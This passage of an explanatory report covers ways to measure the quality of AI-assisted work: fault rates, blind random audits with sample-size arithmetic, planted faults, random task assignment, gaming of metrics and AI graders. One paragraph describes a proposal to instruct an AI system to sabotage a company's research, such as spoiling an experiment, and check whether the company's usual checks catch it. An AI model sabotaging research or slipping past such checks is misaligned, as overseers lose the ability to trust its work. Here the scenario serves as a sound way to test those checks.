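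The estimate largely removes the benefit of splitting one change into five, but it does not measure quality. The models were instructed to treat each merged change as successful, so a faulty feature scores as highly as a sound one, and repairing it adds more hours. Epoch AI excluded some code that had been merged, reverted and merged again, but a team would also need to subtract other rework.

### Measures for writing and analysis

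Most of these measures have a counterpart in other office work, though few offices keep the records they would need.

| Measure | Code | Writing | Analysis | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-window faults | Repairs traced to changes | Corrections to documents | Corrected figures | Unnoticed faults | Low with good records |
| Survival | Time until a line changes | Time until a rewrite | Time until a new calculation | Reasons for the change | Low for code, higher elsewhere |
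| Severity-weighted incidents | Outages and leaks | Harmful advice | Bad decisions based on wrong figures | Rare or hidden harm | Moderate |
| DORA rates | Failed and unplanned deployments | Urgent withdrawals | Urgent corrections to live dashboards | Problems that are not urgent | Low |
| Review depth | Comments and reading time | Sources checked | Calculations repeated | Whether checks work | Low |
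| Comprehension audits | Explaining the design | Defending each claim | Justifying choices about data | Mistakes that staff believe | High |
| Size-adjusted output | Estimated unaided hours | Estimated unaided hours | Estimated unaided hours | Faults and usefulness | Low |

An office could start by numbering every document and recording that number on each later correction. It could then calculate the rate of faults found within a fixed period, much as a software team does.

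### Auditing a random sample

Measures based on repairs or incidents leave out faults that nobody reports, so the team has to look for them. In a blind audit, someone draws a random sample of finished work from before and after the team adopted AI, and removes names, dates and AI labels. Experienced people then examine every item with the same checklist and the same amount of time, as the maintainers in METR's review did on a smaller scale.

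Small samples cannot detect small changes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the fault rates before and after. The number of items needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level for a two-sided test, which covers a fall as well as a rise. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 items per group.

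| Rise in faulty items | Items needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 8% | about 1,055 |
| From 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| From 5% to 15% | about 137 |
| From 5% to 20% | about 72 |

These figures hold only if the auditors find every fault. If they find only half, they see rates of 2.5% and 4%, and the team needs nearly 2,200 items per group to detect the same rise. Work by the same person also tends to be similar, so the team learns less from ten items by one author than from one item by each of ten authors. With ten items per author and a correlation of 0.05 between items by the same author, the team needs about 1,530 items per group instead of 1,055.

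### Planting faults

A team can estimate how many faults its checkers miss by adding some on purpose. Suppose it plants 20 faults in a set of documents, and the checkers find 12 of them (60%) along with 30 real ones. If they also found 60% of the real faults, there were 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total, and 20 remain undetected.

This calculation assumes that real and planted faults are equally easy to find. Planted faults are often easier to find because the people who invent them think of familiar mistakes. If the 30 real faults the checkers found were only 40% of the total, there were 75, and 45 remain. The team can reduce this bias by planting faults that escaped its checks in the past.

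Planting 20 faults also gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding 12 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 78%, which would leave between 8 and 48 real faults undetected. A team that plants 20 faults every month for a year gets a much better estimate and can see whether its checkers are becoming more lenient.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI companies. A company would tell an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling an experiment, and see whether its usual checks caught the attempt. In ordinary work, planted faults can be much milder, such as a wrong date in a contract or a customer who appears twice in a table. Somebody must keep a list of the faults and remove them all before the work goes out.

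### Separating AI's effect from the choice of task

A blind audit can show that AI-assisted work has more faults, but not that AI caused them. Developers may give AI the dullest or hardest tasks, and a team may have changed its staff or products since it adopted AI. Random assignment solves this problem. The team lists its tasks in advance, groups them by size and type, and randomly chooses which tasks in each group people may do with AI. With enough tasks, those where AI is allowed and those where it isn't will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

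Blind grading keeps graders' opinions about AI from influencing the scores. The blinding is never perfect, because a grader may recognise phrases an AI model often uses or notice a comment on every line of code. The team can ask graders to guess which items were AI-assisted. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

Finally, somebody has to follow both sets of work for six months or a year and record repairs, incidents and the time that later changes take, because the graders may miss a badly organised program that works perfectly on the day they see it. The team should compare the tasks by their random assignment, even if someone did not use AI on a task where it was allowed. Otherwise people would again be choosing which tasks count as AI-assisted.

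Randomly assigning individual tasks to be done with or without AI can fail to reveal a decline in quality. If AI doubles the number of drafts, overworked reviewers may check everything less carefully, including work that people wrote without AI. Both groups would then get worse, and the comparison would show no difference. A company would have to randomise whole teams to measure that effect, giving some of them AI several months before others.

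A company may find that few developers will now agree to work without AI, as METR did in its second experiment. It could instead let everyone use AI and send a random half of all AI-assisted changes for a second, deeper review. The additional faults that the second reviewer finds would show how much the normal review misses. The company would not learn whether people would have made fewer mistakes by hand, but it may no longer need to know that.

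### Do audits cost too much?

Examining 2,110 items for half an hour each takes 1,055 hours, or more than six months of one person's work. Whether the audit is worthwhile depends on how much harm a decline does. For a company that merges 300 changes a month, a rise in faults from 5% to 8% means nine extra faults a month, which take 90 hours to repair at ten hours each. If the company then reversed the rise, it would save as many hours as the audit took in about a year. The audit would be worthwhile sooner if the faults also harmed customers.

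A team that merges 50 changes a month would need three and a half years to produce 2,110 changes. It could instead audit about 140, which is enough to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. It could also plant faults to test its reviewers. Auditors can concentrate on changes that handle money or personal data, but Bodkin and colleagues recommend still choosing some changes at random, because a sample of only suspicious changes cannot show a trend.

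Harvey warns that connecting to several systems to get precise data may not be worth the investment, and suggests starting with a conversation about where work gets stuck. This is sensible advice for improving a process, but it is less useful for detecting hidden faults, because the people in the conversation do not know about them either.

### Gaming the quality measures

Goodhart's law applies to quality scores too. A manager who wants a low change fail rate can stop classifying problems as incidents. Reviewers with a target number of comments can write pointless ones, and a bonus for code that lasts would discourage people from rewriting bad code. Harvey advises teams to use several metrics, chosen so that gaming one is likely to worsen another.

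Shore recommends using measurements to compare ways of working with AI, never to judge teams or individuals, and to stop measuring once the comparison is done. People have less reason to cheat when their pay does not depend on the result. But a company that stops measuring altogether will miss faults that take a year to appear, so it should keep tracking the work it has already sampled.

Random audits are harder to game, because authors don't know which items the auditors will choose. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the auditors can still have reasons to be lenient. Internal auditors may face pressure not to delay a release, and outside firms may depend on the company for income. The strongest protection they suggest is compulsory external audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

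### Can AI do the grading?

AI graders could make audits much cheaper, but they can judge poorly when there is no clear test of a right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with a reported 77% for humans. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

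With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The human figure also covers only fairly clear cases, because the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and preferences that people held strongly after discussion. Discussing the pairs and keeping only strong preferences had together raised agreement from 53% to 68% before the researchers added the rule about scores. Human auditors could likewise discuss disagreements before they settle on a grade, though they would still need to report the cases they could not agree on.

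AI does better at some closely related work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments to solve a given AI research problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power. Each experiment gave the model results to learn from, whereas a judge of written proposals gets no such feedback. An AI grader may therefore be more reliable at recalculating figures in a report than at deciding whether the report asked the right question.

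A company can correct an AI grader's results if people measure its mistakes on a sample. Suppose the grader flags 14% of all items. On work that people have also checked, it catches 80% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The true share of faulty items is then

(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.057

or about 6%. If the grader wrongly flags 12% of sound items instead of 10%, the same calculation gives 3%, so the company needs to know that figure accurately. It should also measure the grader's mistakes separately for AI-assisted and other work, in case the grader is more lenient towards writing that resembles its own.

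Rahman and colleagues used this kind of correction to estimate what share of later changes to code were repairs. After they allowed for the classifiers' mistakes, the share was about one in four for both agent-written and human-written code. They had 618 human labels, and repairs are common, whereas faults are rarer. In a random sample of 300 items with a 5% fault rate, only about 15 would be faulty, too few to measure what share of faults the grader catches. Planted faults could provide enough cases, if they are as hard to find as real ones.
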